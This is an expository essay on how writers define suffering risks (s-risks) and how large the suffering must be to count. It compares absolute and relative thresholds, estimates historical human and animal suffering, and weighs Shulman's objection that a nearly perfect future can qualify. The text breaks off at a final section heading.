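# Definitions and size thresholds for suffering risks

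## What a suffering risk is and the wordings in use

A suffering risk, usually shortened to s-risk, is a risk of an event that would cause suffering on an enormous scale. The concept comes from writers on the long-term future, most of them connected with effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find ways to do the most good with limited resources. They agree on the general idea but not on how much suffering qualifies, so a very large and mostly happy future can be an s-risk under one definition and not under another.

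People consider suffering on this scale because the future could contain far more beings than have lived so far. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite estimates, which describe what might be possible and are not forecasts, that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a trillion of the minds around one star had a wretched life, there would be 10^13 wretched lives, more than a thousand for every person now alive. Sotala and Gloor conclude that even a small share of hellish lives would mean vastly more suffering than all the atrocities, abuses and natural causes in Earth's history have produced.

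A suffering risk can come about without anyone intending it. Baumann (2017) gives the example of factory farming. Most people do not want animals to suffer, but they want meat, and indifference combined with the technology to produce it cheaply was enough. *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni, 2023) puts the number of land animals killed for meat at 10 billion or more a year since 1970, rising to about 70 billion by 2020. Baumann sees a similar danger in artificial minds. Philosophers dispute whether such minds could suffer, but if they could, people might find it profitable to run them in huge numbers and might not notice or care how they fared. DiGiovanni adds that suffering risks could also come from deliberate harm by powerful agents or from natural processes in which nobody intervenes. Both writers think a non-negligible probability is enough reason to worry about these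 risks, even for someone who does not expect a bad future.

Any future with sentient beings will contain some suffering, so without a clause about size, a definition of s-risks would include even minor suffering. Severe suffering can also be too small in scope to count. Max Daniel opened a talk in Boston, published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. A man breaks the will of Greta, a human mind copied into a computer, by speeding up time for her so that she spends months in solitary confinement while only a few seconds pass for him. Daniel later told the audience that this was not an s-risk. Greta's suffering is horrible, but she is only one person. He also described s-risks as about as severe as factory farming but larger in scope, which makes even factory farming a precedent for an s-risk rather than an example of one.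 Most of the disagreement about definitions is over how to write the clause about size.

### Basic terms

An event is something that happens, such as the launch of a programme that fills a galaxy with sentient simulations. An outcome is the state of the world that follows. A risk is the possibility that the event happens, and it has a probability. Writers on s-risks don't always keep to these distinctions, though this usually does no harm. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) refers to risks of events, whereas Baumann at one point calls the events themselves s-risks. The choice of verb may matter more, because an event "brings about" only the suffering that would not have occurred without it, while a scenario "involves" all the suffering in it, whatever the cause.

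Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, points out that people call something a risk only if they think it undesirable, so it is debatable whether a mixed future, with many horrible lives and many fortunate ones, counts as a risk. He thinks it does, and reports that writers on s-risks generally include mixed futures as long as they contain vast severe suffering.

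Some of the definitions rely on expected value, which is the average over all the possibilities, each weighted by its probability. For example:

- Suppose there is a 90% chance that the future contains no suffering and a 10% chance that it contains 1,000 units.
- The expected suffering is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units.

Neither of the two possible futures contains 100 units. The average comes entirely from the unlikely bad one. Baumann judges the seriousness of a risk in the same way, by multiplying its scope by its probability, and argues on this basis that s-risks plausibly outweigh present-day suffering even if they are fairly unlikely.

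Existential risk, or x-risk, is the older concept, and several definitions of s-risk borrow its form. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as a risk of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Althaus and Gloor thought this definition unfortunate because it groups extinction with vast suffering, which many people would regard as much worse. They treat s-risks as a separate category. Daniel introduced s-risks as the worst kind of existential risk, but qualified this with the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could say that humanity had reached its full potential there, which would make the outcome an s-risk but not an x-risk. Whether an s-risk is also an x-risk therefore depends on what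 one counts as potential, which depends on one's values.

Many people who shaped the concept hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering over other aims. In the milder versions, happiness can make up for suffering, but only if there is much more of it. Althaus and Gloor use the term "normative exchange rate" for the amount of happiness needed to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. DiGiovanni gives the example of two people considering an act that leads to one extra case of kidney stones and a thousand extra experiences of falling in love. The person who finds the act unacceptable has more suffering-focused ethics than the one who accepts it. In the strictest versions, no amount of happiness makes up for certain kinds of suffering.

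The concept of an s-risk does not presuppose that suffering matters more than happiness. Sotala and Gloor note that a classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, would want to avoid astronomical suffering but might accept it if it were necessary for a still larger amount of happiness. They can agree that a future contains an s-risk and still prefer that future to an empty universe.

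### How the wording changed

The phrase goes back to Brian Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), in which he asked what would happen if Earth-based intelligence spread into space. He described wild animals on newly habitable planets, sentient simulations, and "suffering subroutines", meaning parts of a large computation that resemble the brain's pain processes closely enough to suffer. He gave a probability of about 70% that a future with space colonisation would contain more suffering than one without it, leaving happiness out of the comparison. He didn't specify how much suffering counts as astronomical, and he hardly needed to in order to discuss whether colonisation would be welcome.

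Althaus and Gloor credit Tomasik with having "essentially coined the term". They date his essay to 2013, when he made some of his major updates, but he first wrote it in December 2011. For the abbreviation, *Launching the EAF Fund*, the Effective Altruism Foundation's November 2018 announcement of a new grant fund, credits Gloor with helping to "coin and establish the term s-risks". The foundation was the parent body of the research group to which Gloor and Daniel belonged.

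In the original wording of their September 2016 essay, Althaus and Gloor defined s-risks as events that would bring about "suffering on an astronomical scale", by which they meant "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". This threshold is absolute, meaning that the amount of suffering required does not depend on how large the future turns out to be or how good the rest of it is.

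Several writers adopted the definition in 2017 with small changes. Daniel fitted it to Bostrom's sentence pattern ("One where an adverse outcome would ..."), put "severe" before "suffering", and replaced "astronomical" with "cosmic". Sotala and Gloor also used "severe" but kept "astronomical", and published their version in an academic journal, *Informatica*. Baumann wrote of suffering "vastly exceeding anything we've done so far". Read literally, this sets a lower threshold because it counts only the suffering that people have caused, whereas "all suffering that has existed on Earth" includes hundreds of millions of years of animals starving and being eaten. Baumann was writing for newcomers and probably did not mean to propose a different measure, but the example shows how easily a paraphrase can change the benchmark. In 2018, in a passage Knutsson quotes, Gloor described a broader class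 of "downside risks". These can involve anything that is bad in itself, whether suffering or something else, but the amount has to be "vastly unprecedented", so the past is still the basis for comparison.

The definition changed in 2019. In the discussion under the Effective Altruism Foundation's announcement, a reader had objected that the definition covered a future he would consider amazing, and one of the fund's managers replied that they were already thinking of changing it. A later comment in the same discussion announced the new version, which defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk, formerly the Foundational Research Institute, put this wording into the essay by Althaus and Gloor, which is marked "Last edited: August 2019".

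This threshold is relative, because how much suffering an event must cause depends on how much suffering one expects the future to contain anyway. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts only "action-relevant" expected suffering, which DiGiovanni explains as suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control. Without this restriction, hardly anything people do would count as significant, because the suffering that life from Earth cannot influence, for instance in regions of the universe too distant to reach, might far exceed the suffering it can.

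The older, absolute wording is still used alongside the newer, relative one. DiGiovanni used the relative wording in 2023. Baumann kept the absolute one in his 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst*, which defines s-risks as scenarios that involve severe suffering vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Knutsson quoted that definition in 2025 as a general and concise explanation of the term. The wiki entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, also gives the absolute wording. The division partly follows organisations. The Center on Long-Term Risk publishes the relative wording, while the Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate group, hosts Baumann's introduction and has Knutsson as an affiliate.

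| Wording | What happens | Which suffering | How much | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, from 2011 | Earth-based life or machines colonise space | All suffering added together | "Astronomical", with no cutoff | No fixed benchmark |
| Althaus and Gloor, original text, 2016 | Events that would bring it about | Suffering, unqualified | "On an astronomical scale", vastly exceeding the benchmark | All suffering on Earth so far |
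| Daniel, 2017 | An adverse outcome would bring it about | Severe suffering | "On a cosmic scale", vastly exceeding the benchmark | All suffering on Earth so far |
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | An adverse outcome would bring it about | Severe suffering | "On an astronomical scale", vastly exceeding the benchmark | All suffering on Earth so far |
| Baumann, 2017 | A development akin to factory farming might cause it | Suffering, unqualified | "On an astronomical scale", vastly exceeding the benchmark | "Anything we've done so far" |
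| Center on Long-Term Risk, 2019 | Events that bring it about | Suffering, unqualified | "Cosmically significant amounts" | Expected action-relevant suffering in the future |
| Baumann, 2022, quoted by Knutsson, 2025 | Scenarios that involve it | Severe suffering | "On an astronomical scale", vastly exceeding the benchmark | All suffering on Earth so far |
| DiGiovanni, 2023 | Events that bring it about | Suffering, unqualified | "Cosmically significant amounts" | Expected action-relevant suffering in the future |
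| *Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, wiki entry | The creation of suffering in the far future | Suffering, unqualified | "On an astronomical scale", vastly exceeding the benchmark | All suffering on Earth so far |

None of these wordings contains a number. "Vastly" could mean ten times or a billion times, and "significant" could mean a tenth of the expected total or most of it. Some wordings include "severe" and others omit it, with little explanation. DiGiovanni writes mainly about intense, involuntary suffering, but says in a footnote that involuntariness is not essential to the definition. He restricts himself to involuntary suffering partly because the claim that all of it is bad is less controversial.

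### A citation trap

The Center on Long-Term Risk changed the definition inside an existing article but kept the article's title, authors and original publication date. As a result, "Althaus and Gloor 2016" now leads to a definition that Althaus and Gloor did not give in 2016. DiGiovanni uses this citation for the phrase about "cosmically significant amounts". The citation is correct for the current page, but a reader who relies on it for the history will wrongly conclude that Daniel, Sotala and Baumann departed from the relative definition a year later, when in fact their definitions came first.

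The original definition survives in an introductory FAQ from before the edit, which quotes it and names the essay as the source, and in forum posts that repeat the same words. A bibliography also lists the essay as Althaus and Gloor (2019), *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, with an abstract that has "astronomical quantities of suffering" where the current summary has "cosmically significant amounts of suffering". The abstract is apparently the older text, even though the bibliography dates the essay to 2019 and the page with the newer text is dated 2016.

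Daniel's talk has a milder form of the problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk placed the relative definition in a note at the top of the page and left Daniel's own absolute definition in the body, so someone citing "Daniel 2017" could be quoting either.

The edit to the essay was also partial. The title and many later sentences still use "astronomical". More confusingly, the Center on Long-Term Risk kept an example in which 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones constitute an s-risk. A reader quoted a version of that example in the 2018 discussion, so it predates the essay's current definition, which it does not clearly satisfy.

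A definition's wording is a more reliable guide to its date than its citation. The phrase "cosmically significant" dates from 2019, even when the citation gives a different year. An author who wants the original threshold from Althaus and Gloor should quote it in full, because a link will take readers to the 2019 wording.

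## Measuring the future against all suffering on Earth so far

Let H be all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Under the original, absolute definition, an event is an s-risk if it would cause at least k × H of suffering, where the multiplier k stands for "vastly".

No author gives a number for k. Sotala and Gloor come closest when they describe an outcome with "many times more" suffering than the history of the Earth. Daniel, in the talk published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, asked his audience to imagine Greta's solitary confinement multiplied by "many orders of magnitude", but this multiplies one person's suffering and doesn't specify how far the result should exceed H.

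The choice of k makes a large difference. Suppose for the moment that only humans count, and that future people suffer as much per year of life as past people did. Humans have lived roughly 3.5 trillion years between them (the next part explains this figure), and about 8 billion people are alive now. If the population stayed at 8 billion:

- k = 2 would require 7 trillion further person-years, which would take about 875 years.
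- k = 1,000 would require 3.5 × 10^15 person-years, or about 440,000 years, which is longer than our species has existed.
- k = 1,000,000 would require 3.5 × 10^18 person-years, or about 440 million years.

A larger population would pass these thresholds sooner. If 10^25 minds lived around a single star, as in the estimate Sotala and Gloor cite, and suffered at the average human rate, they would pass the highest threshold in about 11 seconds. For similar reasons, Knutsson treats the ability to create vast numbers of new beings as a basic risk factor for s-risks. A fixed number of individuals could have horrible and very long lives, but their total suffering would still be small compared with what would be possible if someone could keep creating more individuals.

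### Estimating the historical total

One way to estimate H is to take each kind of animal separately and multiply five quantities:

- N, the number of individuals alive at a time
- T, the number of years for which the kind has existed
- s, the share of their time that they spend suffering
- q, the intensity of the suffering
- w, a weight for the kind of mind, which is 1 for a human and could be lower, or zero, for a simpler animal

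H is the sum of N × T × s × q × w over all kinds. For humans, the number ever born times the average lifespan can replace N × T.

The usual source for the number of births is the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which estimates about 117 billion. At 30 years each, that makes 3.5 trillion person-years. *The scope of human experience* (Fabiano and Clare, 2023) uses a separate life expectancy for each period and gets 3.7 trillion. That total includes roughly 0.3 trillion years that people now alive can still expect to live. Without them, it is about 3.4 trillion.

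The 30-year average lifespan is the weaker of the two inputs. PRB thinks life expectancy averaged only about 10 years for most of human history, and on that assumption Fabiano and Clare get 2.5 trillion. They consider 10 years implausibly low, because hunter-gatherers in the societies anthropologists have studied live about 30 years on average. But PRB reached 117 billion births by assuming 80 births a year per 1,000 people until the year 1. A population needs a birth rate that high only if its members die very young. If they live to 30 on average, about 33 births a year per 1,000 people can keep the population steady. Longer lives would therefore mean fewer births, so multiplying PRB's births by 30 years probably overstates the total.

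Adding up the population year by year avoids this problem. Dividing PRB's births by its birth rates gives about 2 trillion person-years. *The funnel of human experience* (Eukaryote Writes Blog, 2018), which starts the count in 50,000 BC, gives 1.65 trillion. The human part of H is thus uncertain by a factor of about two, far less than the animal part.

Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there?* puts the number of farmed land animals alive in 2007 at about 24 billion, most of them chickens. The data are rough, since a check against slaughter numbers produced about 10 billion chickens worldwide, while the database had 18 billion. If an average of 12 billion farmed land animals were alive between 1970 and 2020, they lived a combined total of about 6 × 10^11 years in that time, perhaps a fifth or a third of the total for all humans so far. Earlier livestock and farmed fish would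 add to this.

Wild animals are far more numerous. The table below combines the essay's population ranges, which it describes as amateur estimates, with round figures for how long each group has existed. It also assumes that populations were always the same size as today. They surely were not, but even a tenfold error would hardly change the overall comparison.

| Kind | Alive at a time | Years | Years of life lived |
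|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Now 8 × 10^9, far fewer for most of history | About 200,000 | 2 to 3.5 × 10^12 |
| Farmed land animals since 1970 | 1.2 × 10^10 | 50 | 6 × 10^11 |
| Wild land vertebrates | 10^11 to 10^14 | 3 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^22 |
| Fish | 10^13 to 10^15 | 4 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^21 to 4 × 10^23 |
| Land arthropods | 10^17 to 10^19 | 4 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^27 |
| Nematodes (roundworms) | 10^20 to 10^22 | 4 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^30 |

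Land arthropods include spiders, mites and springtails as well as insects, so the figure for insects alone would be lower. Baumann's narrower 2017 benchmark would exclude most of the last four rows.

These are years of life, and only part of each year is suffering. The share and the intensity are much harder to estimate than the number of animals. Fabiano and Clare offer a few partial figures for humans. For instance, they multiply births by the length of labour and find that women have spent between 137 million and 659 million years giving birth, or 0.004% to 0.018% of all human life-years. Such estimates can easily go wrong. The same document puts the time people have spent enslaved at 850 million life-years and calls this nearly a quarter of all life-years, but a quarter of 3.7 trillion would be more than 900 billion. For a fish or a beetle, one can only guess the share and intensity.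 The calculations that follow treat s and q as equal for all animals, so a human year and an insect year differ morally only in the weight w. Someone who thinks that insects suffer a tenth as much of the time can divide the weight by ten.

### How much the small animals matter

If land arthropods have a weight of zero, they add nothing to H. If each counts for one quadrillionth (10^-15) of a human, the upper estimate of 4 × 10^27 arthropod-years equals 4 × 10^12 human years, about as much as all of human history. At a weight of one millionth, they contribute about a billion times as much as humans, and at a weight of 1, about 10^15 times as much.

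Some people weight animals by brain size to make the weights less arbitrary. Reducing Suffering calculates that a dust mite's brain has a volume of about 2 × 10^-8 cubic centimetres, roughly 10^-11 of the 1,700 to 1,900 cubic centimetres inside a human skull. If every land arthropod had that weight, together they would still contribute 4 × 10^16 human-year equivalents, more than ten thousand times the human total. The essay also conjectures that mites have smaller neurons and use them far more efficiently, which would be a reason to give them more weight than volume suggests.

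Counting neurons gives a different answer. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2017) estimates that Earth has 10^23 to 10^24 neurons, most of them in small land arthropods, fish and nematodes. A human brain has about 86 billion, so that is enough for 1 to 12 trillion human brains. Over 400 million years, this comes to about 5 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^21 human-year equivalents. Volume and neuron number are both attempts to measure the size of a mind, but they give values of H that differ by a factor of ten thousand or more.

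The next table shows what each value of k would require, in human-year equivalents, under three weights. For simplicity, it leaves out fish, nematodes and wild vertebrates.

| | Only humans count | Land arthropods at 10^-11 | Land arthropods at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 3.5 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^27 |
| k = 2 | 7 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^16 | 8 × 10^27 |
| k = 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^30 |
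| k = 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^33 |

The weight affects the threshold more than the multiplier does. Increasing k from 2 to 1,000,000 raises the threshold by a factor of 500,000, while changing the weight from the first column to the last raises it by a factor of about 10^15.

Take the earlier example of 10^13 wretched lives around one star. If each lasts a century, they add up to 10^15 years. That is nearly 300 times H if only humans count, so the case passes at k = 2 and fails at k = 1,000. With arthropods at 10^-11 it amounts to a fortieth of H and fails at any k. (A wretched year contains more suffering than an average one, so these ratios are too low, perhaps by a factor of ten or a hundred.)

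If the 10^25 unhappy beings in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example each lived a century, they would live 10^27 years in total. This far exceeds every threshold in the first two columns. In the third column it is only a quarter of H, so if an insect's year counts as much as a human's, the Center's example of an s-risk would contain less suffering than Earth has already had. With the lower estimate of arthropod numbers, it would be 25 times H.

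Even people who study s-risks do not always seem to consider insects. DiGiovanni writes that factory farming "plausibly caused a large fraction of total historical suffering on Earth". Wild fish together live at least 10^13 animal-years in a single calendar year, more than ten times as many as farmed land animals have lived since 1970. DiGiovanni's claim can be true only if small wild animals count for very little or suffer very little, and on that view H is close to the first column.

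### A benchmark that rises over time

Because H covers suffering "so far", its size depends on the date. Humans now add about 8 billion person-years every year, so if only humans count, H will double in about 250 to 440 years, depending on the starting estimate. Eukaryote Writes Blog calculates that half of all human experience has taken place since 1309, and that people alive in 2018 had lived 15% of it. If insects count fully, one more year adds only a 400-millionth to H.

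The drift is small in practice. The ten years after Althaus and Gloor published their definition added 2% to 4% to the human total, which is much less than the uncertainty about k. The problem is more one of principle. Suppose that k = 2 and that a catastrophe qualifies by causing exactly 2H of suffering. The historical total is now 3H, so a second catastrophe of the same size comes to only two-thirds of the total and does not qualify. Fixing the date would solve this, for example by defining H as all suffering on Earth up to 2016. Althaus and Gloor probably meant something like this anyway, since they were comparing the future with the past as they knew it.

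### A long future on Earth

A future could exceed H even if nobody leaves the Earth, although the word "astronomical" suggests space. Our World in Data describes a scenario in which humanity survives for another 800,000 years, about as long as a typical mammal species would. With a stable population of 11 billion and lives of 88 years, about 100 trillion people would live in that time. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates that the expected number of future lives is at least that large if humanity stays on Earth. On either estimate, there would be about a thousand future people for each person who has lived so far.

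In the first scenario, those people would live 8.8 × 10^15 years in total. If they suffered at the historical rate, and only humans count, the total suffering would be about 2,500 times H. That meets the threshold at k = 1,000 without any new technology, dictatorship or disaster. If people suffered a hundredth as much per year, the total would still be 25 times H. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, similarly warns that the future could contain vastly more suffering than the past, especially if there are many more individuals in it.

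Anyone who wants the term to cover only exceptional outcomes therefore has a reason to choose a large k. Giving weight to insects has a similar effect. With 10^19 land arthropods, H already includes 400 million years of nature, so another 800,000 years would add only 0.2%, and another billion years would add only two and a half times H. If insects count, almost nothing that happens on Earth could be an s-risk, and the term would apply mainly to space settlement or to vast numbers of artificial minds. A future can also meet the threshold and be very good for nearly everyone in it (see the next section).

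### Adding suffering or containing it

If the wording is "bring about", the event has to add k × H of suffering, but if it is "involve", the future only has to contain that much.

The total suffering in a scenario can exceed the threshold even when the suffering caused by the event does not. Let k = 10, so that the threshold is 10H, and suppose that the future would contain 9H of suffering in any case. An event that adds 2H brings the total to 11H, but the event itself caused only 2H. Now suppose that machines replace all wild nature, which would otherwise have contained 11H of suffering, and that the machines suffer 12H. This event passes the threshold only if the 11H it prevented is not subtracted from the 12H it caused, and none of the definitions specifies whether to subtract it.

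Subtracting also requires a baseline. The 800,000 ordinary years on Earth add nothing compared with the future that people expect by default. Compared with extinction next year, they add 2,500H of human suffering, and humanity's survival becomes the event that brings it about. S-risks have no agreed baseline, so a writer who uses "bring about" should state one. The "involve" reading needs no baseline, but it applies the term to an entire future even though there may be no particular event in it to blame.

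Sotala and Gloor's classification of outcomes adds a complication. In what they call an astronomical suffering outcome, part of the population "at some point in time" suffers enough to overwhelm all the suffering in Earth's history. But H is a total over hundreds of millions of years, and suffering at a single moment is a rate, so the comparison needs a length of time. The suffering of 10^13 wretched minds would add up to about three times the human-only H over a year, but only a small fraction of it over a day. Sotala and Gloor mention in a footnote that one could add a category for suffering summed over all generations, but they leave it out for simplicity. Their main definition of an s-risk is not restricted to suffering at one point in time, so a future that accumulates its suffering slowly can still be an s-risk.

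### The case for an absolute threshold

The historical benchmark has lasted despite these gaps, partly because people can picture it. A number such as 10^27 means little to most people, but they know something about famines, plagues, wars and slaughterhouses, and can understand what it would mean for the future to be far worse than all of them together. The benchmark can still cause misunderstanding, because a listener who thinks only of human history and a speaker who includes insects may accept the same definition while their thresholds differ by a factor of 10^15.

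The benchmark also does not depend on forecasts. Deciding whether an event would qualify requires estimates of how much suffering it would cause and how much has occurred so far. It does not require knowing how long humanity will last, whether it will settle other planets, or how likely each possibility is. Estimates of past suffering are poor, but the past is fixed, and historians and biologists can learn more about it.

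People with very different expectations can therefore use the same threshold. Suppose an optimist expects the future to contain 10H of suffering, a pessimist expects 10,000H, and they agree on k = 50. Both can then count an event that would cause 100H as an s-risk. If they instead measured the event against the suffering each expects, it would be ten times the optimist's figure and one per cent of the pessimist's, and they might well disagree about whether it is an s-risk.

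People would still have to agree on how much small animals count, but in some scenarios this matters less than it seems from the tables. If humans spread wildlife like the Earth's to a thousand planets, and it lasted as long there as it has here, the resulting suffering would be about 1,000H whether a beetle counts as much as a human or a trillionth as much, because the weight changes the new suffering and the old in the same proportion. The weight matters most when the future victims are unlike the past ones, for instance when comparing human-like artificial minds with a history made up mostly of insects.

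The weight also matters little for the largest futures. If humanity settled ten million galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, with 10^25 minds per star, and one mind in a trillion had a wretched life of a century, those wretched lives would total 10^33 years. That is 250,000 times H if land arthropods get full weight, and still about 250 times H if nematodes also get full weight, using the upper estimate for them.

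## Should a nearly perfect future count?

The absolute definition also covers futures that almost anyone would be glad to see, if one miserable mind in a trillion is enough to push a large future past the threshold. The researcher Carl Shulman made this objection in *longtermism which doesn't care about extinction implications*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Another participant had written that s-risks are a type of existential risk, and Shulman replied that the original definitions do not support this. He gave the example of an intergalactic civilisation that is largely utopian, except that each year one person in 100 billion gets a headache. Under the 2016 definition, both this civilisation and one of the same size in which everyone is tortured all the time are s-risks.

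The argument runs as follows:

1. A civilisation spread over many galaxies would have so many people that even a tiny proportion of suffering would add up to far more than all the suffering on Earth so far.
2. The definition requires nothing else, so a nearly perfect future of that size is an s-risk.
3. A term for a class of risks should pick out risks that matter a great deal, and a few headaches in paradise do not.
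4. The definition therefore draws the line in the wrong place.

Shulman wanted to be able to say that people broadly agree that a future with an s-risk is bad, or at least that an s-risk would be of the highest importance in the history of suffering. The headache future meets neither standard. It fails the first only if happiness has some weight, though Shulman thinks a tiny weight is enough. Even someone who cares only about suffering would agree that it fails the second, because the headaches are trivial next to the torture of everyone.

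### How many headaches

Suppose the civilisation has 10^30 people and lasts for a billion years. At 10^25 minds per star, that population would need only 100,000 stars.

- 10^30 people × 10^9 years ÷ 10^11 = 10^28 headaches
- 10^28 headaches × 4 hours each ÷ 8,766 hours in a year ≈ 4.6 × 10^24 person-years

If only humans count, H is about 3.5 × 10^12 person-years, so people in this future would spend over a trillion times as long with headaches as humans have so far spent alive. An hour of headache may contain less suffering than an average hour of past human life, but even at a thousandth as much, the total would be over a billion times H. Yet someone who lived to 100 in this civilisation would have a one in a billion chance of ever getting a headache.

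Counting insects could change the result. If a year of an insect's life counts as much as a year of a human's, H is around 4 × 10^27, and the headaches come to about a thousandth of it. They exceed H only if an insect's year counts for less than about a thousandth of a human's. But the example's population is fairly small. Shulman was describing a civilisation that makes heavy use of most stars, and at that size the headaches exceed H on almost any view of how much insects count.

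The definition would also allow very little suffering before a future counted as an s-risk. If k = 1,000 and only humans count, the threshold in the earlier example of 10^30 people is 3.5 × 10^15 person-years of ordinary past life, or 3.5 million people at a time over a billion years. This future would therefore be an s-risk if one large city lived as people on average have lived so far, even if nobody else in 100,000 star systems ever suffered.

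The same threshold excludes some terrible outcomes. If all 8 billion people now alive spent the next century in torment, they would live through 8 × 10^11 years of it. Even if each of those years contained a thousand times as much suffering as an average year of past human life, the total would be about 230H. That is below the threshold at k = 1,000, so the century of torment would not count as an s-risk, even though the headache paradise would.

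Critics of negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, use a similar pair of cases. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* describes their objection, which compares a "near-perfect paradise", where a huge number of extremely happy lives each contain one slight bad, with a "small hell" of far fewer lives that are as bad as possible. The slight bads supposedly add up to more than the suffering in the hell, so the negative utilitarian has to choose the hell. A definition of s-risks sorts outcomes without ranking them, so it does not commit anyone to that choice. But it still sorts them oddly, because it too adds up small pains without limit.

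### Existential risk with the same kind of threshold

Shulman traces the problem to a difference between the definitions of existential risk and s-risk. Bostrom measured an existential catastrophe against humanity's potential, so the loss has to be drastic relative to what the future could have been. His wording is not exact either, and *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* discusses how much of the potential a catastrophe must destroy, but the share has to be large.

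One can instead define existential risk the way Althaus and Gloor defined s-risk, as a risk of losing far more welfare than Earth has ever seen. Shulman points out that delaying space settlement by a few minutes would then count as an existential risk if it meant settling one star system fewer, because even one star could support far more minds than Earth has had people. But a civilisation that settles 10^20 systems would have lost only one part in 10^20. Shulman calls such cases "nano-x-risks" and thinks nobody should group them with extinction, or with a fall from 10^20 systems to 10^9, which would leave one system in every 100 billion. He adds that Bostrom discussed such delays in *Astronomical Waste* and concluded that they should not be a priority, because their impact is so small compared with that of existential risk.

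The parallel is not perfect. When a civilisation settles one star fewer, the people who would have lived there never exist, and nobody is worse off in the way that a person with a headache is. Someone who thinks preventing harm matters more than creating happy lives could dismiss nano-x-risks and still care about the headaches.

But comparing the headaches only with other suffering leads to the same conclusion. If all 10^30 people were tortured for the whole billion years, they would endure 10^39 person-years of torture, about 2 × 10^14 times the total duration of the headaches. If the headache future were certain and the hell had a probability of one in a billion, the hell would still contribute about 200,000 times as much expected suffering, even with an hour of torture counted as no worse than an hour of headache.

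One participant in the thread suspected that Shulman was measuring all moral theories on a common scale, which would let the most extreme theory dominate the rest. Shulman answered that he needed no such scale. If, for example, advocates of each theory bargained over what to do, those concerned only with suffering would not use their influence to prevent headaches while hell remained a real possibility. The participant then agreed to having misread the comparison as one between suffering and lost happiness, when it was between small s-risks and far larger ones.

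### An unhappy minority and many Earths

Althaus and Gloor's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes an event that adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future with 10^35 happy ones. This example is less extreme than the headaches because these beings have unhappy lives rather than one bad afternoon. Still, only one being in ten billion is unhappy, which on today's Earth would be fewer than one person. If an unhappy life is as bad as a happy one is good, someone would have to weight suffering more than ten billion times as heavily as happiness to think the suffering outweighs the happiness.

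Althaus and Gloor say that the event is an s-risk but not an existential risk, except, a footnote adds, in the "rather weak sense" that the future would have achieved more if the 10^25 beings had been happy too. So they judge the lost happiness by its tiny share of the whole, but the suffering by its vast absolute amount. This passage, which Shulman quoted, shows the mismatch better than the headaches do, because the lost happiness and the suffering belong to the same 10^25 beings.

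A defender could say that futures this good are too improbable to matter for a definition. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists expected a million times as much happiness as suffering, and they thought that figure much too high. Their own example is ten thousand times more favourable. But the problem also arises at less extreme ratios. If one being in a thousand were unhappy, a future of 10^35 beings would exceed the threshold by even more, and many people would still welcome it.

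A reader of a research agenda on s-risks raised a harder case, resembling the science fiction of the 1950s, in which a slightly more competent humanity settles many planets and turns each into a rough duplicate of Earth. With 8 billion people on each of a thousand planets, human suffering would total more than 2H every year and reach 1,000H in about 440 years. If insects count fully and each planet has wildlife like ours, reaching even 1H would take 400,000 years. With enough planets or enough time, this future is an s-risk.

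The reader thought this future much worse than what is possible, but was not convinced that it would fall short of an "OK" outcome, the standard in Bostrom's maxipok rule, which recommends maximising the probability of such an outcome. The reader added that a different verdict would not be outlandish, depending on how bad life on Earth is now. Some people think life here is good on the whole and would welcome a thousand more planets like it, while others think even one Earth is too many because of what wild animals, or the people with the worst lives, go through. Copying the planet does not change the ratio of good to bad, so the same disagreement applies to the copies.

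For this reason, the example of many Earths is weaker evidence against the definition than the example of headaches. A future with many Earths doesn't count as nearly perfect, because it contains every famine, war and cancer ward a thousand times over. Even someone who welcomes that future overall might want a term for suffering on that scale.

| Future | How much of it is suffering | More than H, if only humans count? | Do people broadly agree that it is bad? | Large compared with the worst futures of its size? |
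|---|---|---|---|---|
| One headache a year per 100 billion people | About 5 parts in 10^15 of the time lived | Yes | No | No |
| 10^25 unhappy beings among 10^35 happy ones | One life in ten billion | Yes | No | No |
| Many planets like Earth | The same share as on Earth | Yes, given enough planets or time | No, they disagree | Probably |
| Everyone suffers torture | All of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

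### Is the risk the event or the whole future?

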